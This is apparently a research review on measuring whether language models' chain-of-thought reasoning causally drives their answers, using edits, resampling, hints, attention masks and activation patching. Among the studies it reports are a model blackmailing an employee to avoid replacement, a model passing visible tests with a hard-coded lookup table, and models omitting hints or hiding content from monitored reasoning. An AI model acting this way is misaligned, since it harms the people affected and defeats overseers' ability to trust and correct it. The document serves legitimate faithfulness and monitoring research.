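Causal strength distinguishes the chain-following and hint-following models even when their transcripts are identical, but its value depends on which prompts the analyst includes. With 1,000 different totals instead of eight, the strength would be about 10 bits, even though the model would be using its reasoning in the same way. The measure also requires knowing how the model responds to mismatched prompts and chains, such as a question about 347 + 586 followed by working for a different sum. An experimenter can test this by pasting in the working,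 but the model may detect the mismatch and start again.

The strengths of individual arrows don't necessarily add up to their joint strength either. In the error-correcting code, each arrow has zero strength on its own, but all of them together have a strength of 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues don't claim that measures that break their postulates are wrong, because the right measure may depend on what it is used for.

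### Influence that ordinary rollouts don't reveal

Channel capacity measures how much influence is possible. It is the highest mutual information that any mix of inputs could produce if the response to each input stayed the same. In the 391 example, the capacity is 0.051 nats however often the model uses each method, whereas the predictive information depends on that frequency and is 0 if the model always uses method A.

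Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity, partly because capacity can depend on inputs too rare to estimate from sparse data. This is less of a problem with a language model, since an experimenter can insert a rare chain of thought as often as necessary. The difficulty is deciding which texts to allow. If any text is allowed, inserting "the answer is no" might be enough to change the answer. The capacity would then show that the model follows instructions in its chain of thought, not that its usual reasoning matters.

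A more serious problem is that the tests can miss the influence of chains the model writes only rarely. Suppose a model normally answers yes, but in one rollout in 1,000 it writes that the request looks like a test and then answers no. This chain shifts the answer's probabilities by about 10 bits, measured as KL divergence, but the average over all rollouts is only 0.011 bits. A sample of 200 rollouts would contain no such chain 82% of the time. Schamberg and Coleman warn that Granger causality and directed information average out such infrequent but strong influences, and they propose a measure that scores each history separately. For a language model, this means reporting the chains with the largest effects as well as the average, though it still misses any chain that never appears in the sample.

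The tests can also miss a cause that works only in certain circumstances. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. Transfer entropy can't detect the link unless the data include a short circuit near flammable material with no other possible cause of fire present.

### Which remedies help

Analysts can sample more varied chains, choose prompts with less predictable answers or force the model to continue from a chain they have changed.

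| Reason for the missed influence | Higher sampling temperature | Different prompts | Forced chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer hardly varies | Helps if some chains then reach other answers | Helps if answers to them vary | Helps |
| Deterministic decoding | Helps | No help | Helps |
| The chain repeats a result | Little help | Little help | Helps if all the statements change together |
| The test controls for later text | No help | No help | Helps if the model rewrites the later text |
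| The influential chain is rare | May make it more common | May make it more common | Helps if the experimenter knows what to insert |

Anwar and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often than the model's unmodified probabilities would. If 5% of the chains for 347 + 586 then contained a slip and the answer followed the written total, the chain would account for all the uncertainty in the answer. If the answer stayed at 933 despite the slips, a zero result would be better evidence that the faulty steps didn't matter.

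A higher temperature changes the behaviour under test, so the result may not apply at the model's usual setting. It can also add randomness to the answer that is unrelated to the reasoning. The analyst can avoid this added randomness by raising the temperature only while the model writes its reasoning, then scoring the answer with the usual probabilities.

Changing the prompts helps if the model's answers to each new prompt vary. For example, an analyst could use longer sums that the model gets right about half the time. But the model is more likely to need written reasoning for those sums, so finding influence there doesn't prove that the chain of thought matters for easier ones.

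Forcing a changed chain is the only remedy of the three that works when the model's own rollouts always give the same answer. Even one altered copy can be informative. If the experimenter removes the carry into the hundreds column from the working for 347 + 586 and the model answers 833, the text has changed the answer. If the model still answers 933, it may have ignored the working or checked the sum and corrected the mistake.

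## Changing the reasoning text and watching the answer

Removing the carry from the working for 347 + 586 is a text intervention. The experimenter changes the chain of thought, leaves the prompt alone and observes the answer. If z is the original chain and z′ the changed one, the effect on the probability of an answer y is

effect = p(y|x,do(z)) − p(y|x,do(z′))

The result depends heavily on the choice of z′. The same model's answer can seem to rely on its reasoning under one edit but not under another.

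### Cutting, rewording and filling

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced early answering in 2023, tried four edits on chains that a 175-billion-parameter assistant had written for multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for the answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the assistant continue from there.
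- They had another model reword the start of the chain, then let the assistant continue.
- They replaced the whole chain with a row of dots.

The results varied widely by task. Removing the chain changed fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on a set of algebra word problems. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the chain than smaller models' did. Rewording the chain made little difference to accuracy, and the dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately.

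Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning tests whether the model relies on a code hidden in its choice of words. If accuracy holds up, it probably doesn't. Replacing the reasoning with dots removes the meaning but keeps the length, which tests whether the model benefits only from the extra computation it performs while processing more tokens. The table shows what each edit should do under four simple explanations of how the reasoning affects the answer.

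| What the answer depends on | Paraphrase | Dots of the same length | Reversed reasons, same last line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons | No change | May change | May change |
| A letter stated in the last line | No change | May change | No change |
| A code in the choice of words | May change | May change | May change |
| Extra computation alone | No change | No change | No change |

The first two rows differ only in the last column. Paraphrase and filler tests can rule out a hidden code and extra computation, but they can't show that the stated reasons drive the answer. A model that copies "so the answer is B" gives the same results on these tests as one that follows the argument.

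The filler result also depends on training. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to use rows of dots to solve two artificial problems that the models couldn't solve by answering directly. The one assistant tested in 2023 didn't benefit from dots, but a later model might.

### Replacing the reasoning

A more drastic edit replaces the model's reasoning with unrelated reasoning. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this with ten models on arithmetic, mathematics and logic problems in *Correlation or Causation*. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long exploratory passage (the "thinking") and then a shorter explanation. The experimenters randomized each part separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tasks.

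| Task | GPT-4, own reasoning | GPT-4, randomized | DeepSeek-R1, own reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, explanation randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 9-digit numbers | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 27.8 |
| Multiplying 3-digit numbers | 81.6 | 4.0 | 99.0 | 65.2 |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 70.8 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 79.3 |
| FOLIO (deduction) | 68.6 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 63.7 |
| LogiQA (reading and logic) | 68.8 | 68.3 | 80.7 | 74.0 |

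The change in accuracy is an average treatment effect, the standard measure in a clinical trial. Fu and colleagues divide it by the largest possible fall so that models with different starting accuracies can be compared. For DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication, the relative effect is (99.0 − 65.2) / 99.0, or 34.1%.

To decide whether an effect is real, they use McNemar's test, which suits experiments that ask the same questions twice. It ignores every question that the model got right both times or wrong both times. If b questions went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is

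(b − c)² / (b + c)

and the threshold at the 1% level is 6.63. Suppose 30 answers got worse and 10 got better. The statistic is 20²/40, or 10, which passes. If 60 got worse and 40 got better, the net loss is still 20, but the statistic is only 4.

Fu and colleagues draw an arrow in the causal graph only when their test detects an effect. This treats a failure to detect an effect as evidence that there is none. The graph has no arrow for GPT-4 on FOLIO, even though the model got a net 10 fewer of 204 questions right when its reasoning was random. It does have one for DeepSeek-R1 on addition, where a misleading hint in the prompt led to a net 9 fewer correct answers out of 500. The test also measures only correctness, so it misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

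Subject to those cautions, the reasoning had a significant effect in 28 of 30 combinations of reasoning model and task, against 16 of 30 for ordinary models. Fu and colleagues call a structure ideal if the reasoning affects the answer but a misleading hint doesn't when the reasoning is held fixed. They found this structure in 63% of cases for reasoning models and 30% for ordinary ones. The rate was 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It was 50% for three models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same as for an ordinary Qwen model of similar origin.

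Randomizing DeepSeek-R1's thinking lowered its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. The thinking may still affect the answer through the model's explanation, which the experimenters held fixed. A test of the total effect would randomize the thinking and let the model write a new explanation.

### Damaging one step

Replacing everything can't show which parts of a chain matter. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make small random changes to the numbers in a single step, then cut the chain off there and ask for the result. They repeat the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too. Their True Thinking Score averages the sizes of the two effects:

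score = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed| )

The second comparison accounts for redundancy between reasoning steps. In an invented example, a model divides 391 by 17 in one step and later writes "17 × 23 = 391". Changing 391 to 393 in the later line lowers the probability of a yes only from 0.97 to 0.95, because the earlier division still supports that answer. When the earlier numbers are changed too, the probability is 0.80 with the original line and 0.30 with the altered one. The score averages the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, whereas the first comparison alone would have suggested that the line was almost irrelevant.

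On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model seemed to check its work. Decorative and influential steps alternated within a chain, so a reader can't skip to a single influential section.

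As a check, the researchers removed steps from chains written by Nemotron3-Super-120B and asked again. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its average output length fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.

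The score is biased against early steps, because the model must answer immediately after the step. A step such as "I'll try the primes in order" may determine the rest of the solution without making a "yes" answer more likely at that moment. Later steps scored higher on average, which may be partly due to this design. Changing numbers also tests calculations better than plans, which may contain no numbers to change.

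#### Confidence in place of the answer

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also damage one step and cut off the rest, but they measure the model's margin. This is the gap between its raw scores for the correct answer and for the best wrong one, scaled by how much its scores usually vary. Their measure, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears:

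NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − damaged margin) / |clean margin|

A value of 100 means the correct answer has lost its whole lead. The measure can detect a loss of confidence too small to change the answer. Ye and colleagues tested three small models on 100 examples of each task, all of which the model had answered correctly with its reasoning unedited. The table covers GSM8K's word problems and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. A typical edit in PrOntoQA changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus".

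| Model | NLDD on GSM8K | NLDD on PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

The negative value means that Gemma became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error. A chain with no influence would score about zero, but this one changed the margin by half. The text claim is therefore true of Gemma here, although Ye and colleagues interpret the result as a complete causal disconnection between the reasoning and the answer. The influence runs against the content of the text, which counts against the reasons claim.

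The paper also describes a "reasoning horizon", a peak of influence 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which the steps matter little. The individual results are less regular. The peak came at step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek-Coder on GSM8K, and at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on PrOntoQA, so no steps followed it there. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that, because they cut off the chain, a low value could mean either that the model does not rely on the damaged step or that the steps before it are already enough.

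#### Removing a step and watching the next ones

An edit can also show how one step affects another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence from a chain, kept the others, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the removed one as a cause. The models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, always output their most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the original and rewritten sentences from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, rated 2 or less or 8 or more.

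They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about reasoning chains for simple word problems. For each question, the participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them picked the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

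In one question, about a man who runs sprints, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that earlier sentence, the model started a different sentence about what to find first. A reader would naturally trace the 60-meter sentence to the earlier one that gives the length of each sprint.

This result weakens the assumption that a reader can see from the text how the reasoning works, but it is weaker evidence about what drives the answer. The 60 metres also appear in the prompt, so the model still has that figure when one mention is removed. Removing the remark about breaking the problem down may have changed only what the model wrote next, and both models solved all the problems. Levy and colleagues measured influence between sentences, and a sentence can change the order of the steps in a solution without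 changing the answer.

### Planted errors as an instrument

Sometimes an experimenter can disturb a cause but can't control everything that biases the measurement. Statisticians then look for an instrument, a source of variation that is unrelated to the confounders and affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. For example, a lottery for places on a job-training programme changes who gets trained, but winners are on average no more motivated than losers.

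*FACT-E* uses planted errors in this role. It tries to judge whether the later part of a chain follows from the earlier part, while removing the bias that comes from a language model's tendency to rate its own writing highly. It keeps the start of a chain and has the model write a second continuation containing an error. In one example, the original continuation correctly finds that a triangle's hypotenuse is 10 and the side in question is √51. The faulty one wrongly treats that side as the hypotenuse and gets 10. A judge model compares the two continuations, and the score is the share of comparisons in which it picks the original. Since the same model wrote both, a bias towards its own style should not favour either.

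The planted error may not be a valid instrument, however. If it also makes the text clumsy, it can change the judge's rating by reducing fluency as well as by breaking the logic. *FACT-E* also multiplies this score by the judge's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer, so the result measures how good the reasoning looks to a judge, not whether it drives the answer. A model could write a perfectly coherent chain that gets a high score and still take its answer from the prompt.

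### When the model notices the edit

An edited chain of thought, unlike one pasted back unchanged, may put the model in a state that it never reaches by itself. The model's behaviour in that state may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary rollouts.

Ye and colleagues try to keep their edits plausible by limiting perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model per token. An edited text's perplexity can be at most 1.5 times the original's on GSM8K and 3.5 times on the other tasks. Even the stricter limit allows a 100-token text to become about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less probable after editing.

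A model may correct an error inserted into its reasoning. Suppose an experimenter changes "17 × 23 = 391" to "17 × 23 = 401" and lets the model continue 100 times. In 60 continuations, the model writes that the product looks wrong, recalculates and gives its original answer, yes. In another 20, it answers yes without reacting to the edit, and in the remaining 20 it answers no. Counting only changed answers gives an effect of 20%. Reading the continuations shows that the edit influenced at least 80 of them, and that the model checks its text closely enough to recover from the error.

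Zhao and colleagues force the model to answer immediately, which prevents it from correcting the changed reasoning in writing. But the model can still redo the calculation internally, and this kind of interruption may never have occurred in its training. Lanham and colleagues insert a mistake and let the model continue reasoning, so their results aren't directly comparable to those from forced answers.

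A changed answer can also mislead. If the prompt asks about 391 and the working refers to 401, the model may treat the mismatch as a misreading of the question and answer about the wrong number. The answer then changed because the text became inconsistent, which doesn't show that the original line influenced the answer. Garcia found that even a sentence as innocuous as a promise to verify the computation reversed the sign of most answers.

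A control edit helps separate these explanations. The experimenter makes a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as an error in a number the solution never uses. If the relevant error changes 40% of answers and the irrelevant one changes 35%, most of the effect comes from the tampering itself. Ye and colleagues generated paraphrases for a similar purpose, but a paraphrase doesn't introduce an inconsistency, so it controls only for the change in wording.

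### Letting the model write the alternative

*Thought Anchors* avoids handwritten edits by resampling a sentence and letting the model continue to an answer, so every alternative is something the model might have written. It found that sentences that made plans or expressed doubts about earlier work tended to matter more than calculations. A test that changes numbers and forces an answer is least suited to detecting the importance of such sentences.

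Macar and colleagues directly compared resampling sentences with inserting them on decision tasks. Insertions had small and unstable effects, while resampled sentences with the same intended property had larger ones. An experimenter who relied on insertions might therefore have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

They also used resampling to test stated motives. In one scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be replaced and can blackmail an employee to prevent this. Its reasoning sometimes includes sentences about preserving itself, which seem to explain the blackmail. Resampling those sentences had little effect on whether the model blackmailed the employee. This result is evidence against the reasons claim, which the experiment tests almost directly.

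A model may also restate a sentence after an experimenter removes it. To measure the full effect of removal, Macar and colleagues kept resampling whenever the content returned. Important planning statements often came back several times, so a single removal would have made them look unimportant, but removing them permanently had a large effect.

Resampling has the same limitation as predictive information. If a model writes the correct carry in every rollout, there is no alternative to compare it with. If a sentence with a different meaning appears 2% of the time, collecting 50 of them takes about 2,500 samples. Repeatedly blocking a statement also makes the text less typical of the model with each round, even though the model wrote all of it.

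Resampled sentences also differ from the original in more than one way. A new sentence may propose another method, sound less certain and be twice as long, so attributing the whole effect to the change in meaning can be a mistake. A handwritten edit can change one number and nothing else. Resampling is therefore better for estimating how much a step normally matters, while controlled edits are better for identifying which feature of the step is responsible. When both produce a large effect in the same direction, unnatural text is unlikely to explain it.

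### Hints and missing causes

Hint experiments change the prompt and let the model write its own reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that hinted at a wrong answer, for example by having the user suggest it or by making (A) the correct option in every worked example. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

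Later reasoning models disclosed hints more often, but still not reliably. In similar tests that Anthropic ran in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

These tests check whether the reasoning omits a cause of the answer, not whether the reasoning affects the answer. Like the colleague's remark about New York, a hint can affect the answer entirely through reasoning that never mentions it. A model can also mention a hint in full and answer without using the rest of what it wrote.

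Disclosure rates also need a no-hint baseline. Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 rollouts without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one, and 15 of those 60 mention the hint. The simple disclosure rate is 15/60, or 25%. But about 20 of the 60 would probably have answered B anyway, and leaving out a hint that made no difference isn't an omission. If all 15 mentions came from the 40 rollouts that the hint changed, the disclosure rate among those 40 would be 37.5%. A single transcript doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer.

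Fu and colleagues used a hint for another purpose. They held the reasoning fixed and added "I think the answer is w", where w is a wrong answer, so any effect of the hint had to bypass the written reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy on addition fell from 99.8% to 82.6%, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy never fell by more than 1.8 percentage points. Resistance to the hint is desirable, but it does not show how openly a model would report a hint that did sway it.

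It is also becoming harder to interpret reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the tests didn't measure how often models do it without instructions. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning includes.

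### Answering with nothing on the page

The simplest intervention is to remove the written reasoning altogether. If accuracy collapses, the model needed to write something. This happens on fewer problems as models improve at reasoning internally. The AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes.

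Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after initial training, meaning they were better at predicting text, also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. They treat it as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still write one and use it.

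A test of necessity can't distinguish those cases. Suppose an older model is right 90% of the time with a chain and 20% without one, while a newer model is right 95% of the time with a chain and 90% without one. Writing a chain adds 70 percentage points to the older model's accuracy but only 5 to the newer model's. Yet if an experimenter inserts a chain with a plausible error, both models might follow it to the wrong answer every time. The text would then control the newer model's answer as much as the older model's.

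A model's ability to work out an answer internally also complicates every other test that looks for a change in the answer. When GPT-4 solved additions correctly after reading random reasoning, it may have worked them out from the prompt. Fu and colleagues classify a case as memorization when neither the reasoning nor the hint affects the answer, but a fresh internal calculation would produce the same result. The steps that Zhao and colleagues found to be decorative may be so only because MATH problems are now easy for large models. The same kind of step might be necessary on a harder problem.

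Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by first asking each question without a chain, then editing only the chains for questions the model got wrong. For these questions, the written reasoning contributed something the model couldn't supply when answering directly. This selects hard questions, so the results don't carry over to easy ones, where the model may behave differently. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, most suitable mathematics problems would take a strong student more than 40 minutes. The chains for these problems are likely to be long, with many opportunities to repeat a result or repair a damaged step.

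On the remaining questions, an unchanged answer after an edit has at least three explanations. The model may have ignored the text, read it and corrected the error, or used the prompt to calculate the answer separately. If the model answers immediately, all three can produce the same output, so distinguishing them requires examining or changing the model's internal states, for example by activation patching.

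## Intervening inside the network

An answer may stay the same after an edit to the chain of thought for different reasons, which involve different routes through the network. For every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, partly through attention, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The answer can therefore get information directly from the prompt's tokens or from the chain of thought's tokens, and researchers can block, measure or alter each route.

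### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Which earlier tokens the answer can draw on | The text and the weights |
| Gradient | Nothing; the calculation gives the effect of a tiny change to each token | Everything |
| Activation patching | The hidden states of chosen tokens at one layer, which the experimenter replaces with states from another run | The text already written and all the states in earlier layers |

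*CASE* proves that when a mask hides the prompt from the answer, the prompt can affect the answer only through the hidden states at the chain's tokens. The model computed those states while attending to the prompt, so they can hold information that the chain's text omits. In the question about Rome and New York, the state at the word "winters" could carry the colleague's opinion to the answer.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found evidence of such a route. The experimenters put a suggestion in the prompt and used patching to trace its effect on the output. In Gemma-4-E4B, patching only the spaces, tabs and line breaks in the response recovered 11.4% of the effect, and adding the question tokens raised this to 16.2%. In a small DeepSeek model, patching the question tokens together with the line breaks and punctuation in the response recovered 19.3%.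 Patching equal numbers of random tokens recovered much less. Most of the effect was not located, but some of it passed through whitespace that looks blank to a reader.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied attention masks to Qwen3-235B, which multiplies four-digit numbers better when the prompt includes meaningless filler tokens, and found that no single attention route accounted for the benefit. On a counting task, blocking attention among the filler tokens reduced accuracy more than blocking their attention to the question, which suggests that the model builds up a result across the filler tokens.

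### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for faithfulness: sufficiency (the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer), completeness (given the chain, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer) and necessity (the answer depends causally on the chain). They measure sufficiency as H_q(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when a separate reference model, q, is given the chain. This tests whether the text is informative to an outside reader.

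Attention masks give one measure of completeness, the prompt's direct effect on the answer, and one of necessity:

direct effect = D( p(y|x,z) ‖ p(y|z) ), with the prompt hidden from the answer

necessity = D( p(y|x,z) ‖ p(y|x) ), with the chain hidden from the answer

A faithful chain should have a low direct effect and high necessity. The masked p(y|x) is a version of the no-chain baseline.

The other measures use gradients. Let g_t be how strongly the log probability of the answer responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent token t. Then

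direct effect = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

necessity = (sum of g_t over the chain) / (sum of g_t over all tokens)

If the gradients add up to 20 for the prompt, 70 for the chain and 10 for the answer's own tokens, the direct effect is 0.2 and the necessity is 0.7. The formula doesn't correct for length, so a long chain can get a large share even if each of its tokens matters little.

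To check the measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The chain did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so they expected a good measure to rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

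The entropy measure showed that Qwen3-8B's chains left less uncertainty about the answer, and the gradient measure showed that its gradients were more concentrated on the chain and less on the prompt. But the mask-based measure of necessity ranked the models in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant.

### Why one measure reversed the ranking

Jia and colleagues conclude that the mask-based measure of necessity is biased and can't be trusted alone. They also found a problem with the mask-based direct effect, which depended strongly and irregularly on the answer's entropy in a model trained to repair code, especially when the model was almost certain of its answer.

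KL divergence is sensitive to confidence. The divergence is 0.32 nats if a mask lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 69%, but only 0.19 nats if it lowers the probability from 65% to 35%, although both falls are 30 percentage points. Two models could therefore get different scores because one is more confident. The necessity measure has the same form, so entropy may have distorted it too, but the code-repair result doesn't show that it did on GPQA.

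The disclosure rate may be a poor benchmark for necessity, because a model can disclose a hint without using its chain of thought. Suppose it writes "the hint says B, so I'll choose B" but takes the B directly from the prompt. Hiding the chain would leave the answer at B, and an accurate measure of necessity would be close to zero. The study also kept only questions on which the hint changed the answer, so the prompt often supplied an answer that the model was ready to give. Qwen3-8B's low necessity score could therefore be correct. Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent, so a disclosure rate need not rank models by necessity.

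This doubt extends to the measures that gave the expected ranking. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The significance tests show that the models' scores differ, but not that the scores track faithfulness. The two gradient measures are also shares of the same total, so one tends to rise when the other falls, and their agreement is little more than one piece of evidence. A stronger check would use models trained to reach their answers by a known route.

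Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes, so a statement can have a small gradient even if replacing it completely would change the answer. Jia and colleagues treat the gradient measures as their primary ones, but call all their measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

### Training answers to depend on the chain

The same study tried to strengthen the route from reasoning to answer. Each round of reinforcement learning ends with an update to the model's weights. Jia and colleagues left the model's responses and their scores alone and tried four changes to the update:

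- The update mask hides the prompt from the answer while the software calculates the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation intact but stops the update from directly reinforcing the answer's attention to the prompt.
- CoT Gradient lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the prompt's hidden states in a way that increases the model's training loss, then trains the model to withstand the disturbance.

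They first trained Gemma3-1B on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

The chain could mention the guess without the mention affecting the answer, so the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain and compared how far the answer's probabilities moved. As ordinary training went on, the prompt's influence increasingly exceeded the chain's. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, the chain had about as much influence as the prompt or more, while FACT's results were less consistent. Because the experiment changed the text, it is better evidence than the rate of mentions that the text affected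 the answer.

In a second task, Gemma3-4B could pass a program's visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. Every version of the model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the reasoning, and the gradient mask didn't help. With the other three methods it appeared much more often, and results were similar in a 12-billion-parameter model. In the paper's printed example, however, the reasoning begins with a routine analysis of bugs and then writes out the table, so a monitor could spot the cheating but the stated reasons still don't explain it.

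The effect also carried over to hints the model had not seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics and then tested it with wrong hints. With CoT Gradient, when the model followed a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint about 90% of the time, though the method didn't make the model follow hints less often.

### Patching a stated step

Masks and gradients show how much the answer depends on the chain as a whole. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tests whether the content of one step reaches the answer, using patches with a predictable result. Its prompts contain facts about invented names. In a similar example, the tutor of Blick is Grunkum, the rival of Grunkum is Dorvane, and the question is "Who is the rival of Blick's tutor?" The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum", "Step 2: Dorvane" and then the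 answer, Dorvane.

The experimenters also run a prompt with one fact changed, so that Blick's tutor is Felsty, and save the hidden states where the model writes "Felsty". They then return to the original run, replace the hidden states at "Grunkum" with the saved ones, and let the model continue. The original prompt also includes the fact that Felsty's rival is Marn. If the model uses the content of step 1, it should now answer Marn, even though the text still reads "Grunkum". A patch that merely disrupted the calculation would rarely produce that name, so this experiment comes closer to testing the reasons claim than counting every changed answer does.

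Each question needed two to six lookups. Qwen3-4B answered 224 of the 250 correctly and in the proper format, and the researchers patched every step of those responses.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Answers that moved to the predicted alternative |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model write a new chain | 83% |
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
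| Patch the same states in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

When the researchers patched in a name from an unrelated question, the answer changed to that name in only 1–15% of cases. Patching the stated step no longer had any effect by layer 20 of 36, presumably because earlier layers had already passed the relevant information to later tokens. The researchers treat the score for the fact in the prompt as the ceiling. The score for the stated step is about 93% of that ceiling, although the paper reports 96%.

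Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often the model relies on a stated step. In matched cases, 111 answers changed only after a text edit and 14 only after a patch. McNemar's statistic is 97²/125, or about 75, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The explanation is less certain, but some of the difference may come from incomplete patches. A text edit replaces the name at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name's states in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to them. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the longer one. Even patching the fact in the prompt changed fewer answers than editing the text did. The researchers also point out that a text edit appears in the model's context, while a patch does not.

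The gap between text editing and patching was 20.2 percentage points on questions with two lookups and 6.6 points on questions with six. Patching changed 75–79% of answers however many lookups a question required, so the gap must have narrowed mainly because text edits became less effective. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane warn that text editing may exaggerate faithfulness most on easy questions, where fluent reasoning is also most convincing.

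For Qwen3-1.7B, patching moved 54.8% of answers and text editing moved 67.6%. The patching score fell from 68.4% at two lookups to 29.7% at six, which the paper interprets as the smaller model's reasoning turning into narration on harder questions. But the text-editing score was only 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so it must also have fallen by at least 28 points. Both tests require the model to follow the alternative path correctly to the end, so the declines may partly reflect a weak model making mistakes after reading the altered step. The smaller model also had only 120 usable runs.

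The task makes an effect easier to find, because each lookup needs the name from the previous one. The study covers two small models from the same family, with the most probable token selected at every step. Results may differ for mathematics or code.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Another patching study gave Qwen3-4B a score of zero. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replace the hidden states at the chain's tokens with states from a run without the chain. They then measure the fall in the answer's log probability, d_chain, and compare it with the fall after patching the same number of random tokens elsewhere, d_control:

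CoT Mediation Index = (d_chain − d_control) / (d_chain + d_control)

If patching the chain lowers the log probability by 3 nats and the control patch lowers it by 1, the index is 0.5. The researchers set the index to zero when it would be negative or when both falls are tiny.

On 20 yes/no questions, the average score across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen3-4B. The paper suggests that training a model to reason matters more than its size, and describes low scores as possible "bypass", in which the model reaches its answer without using the reasoning.

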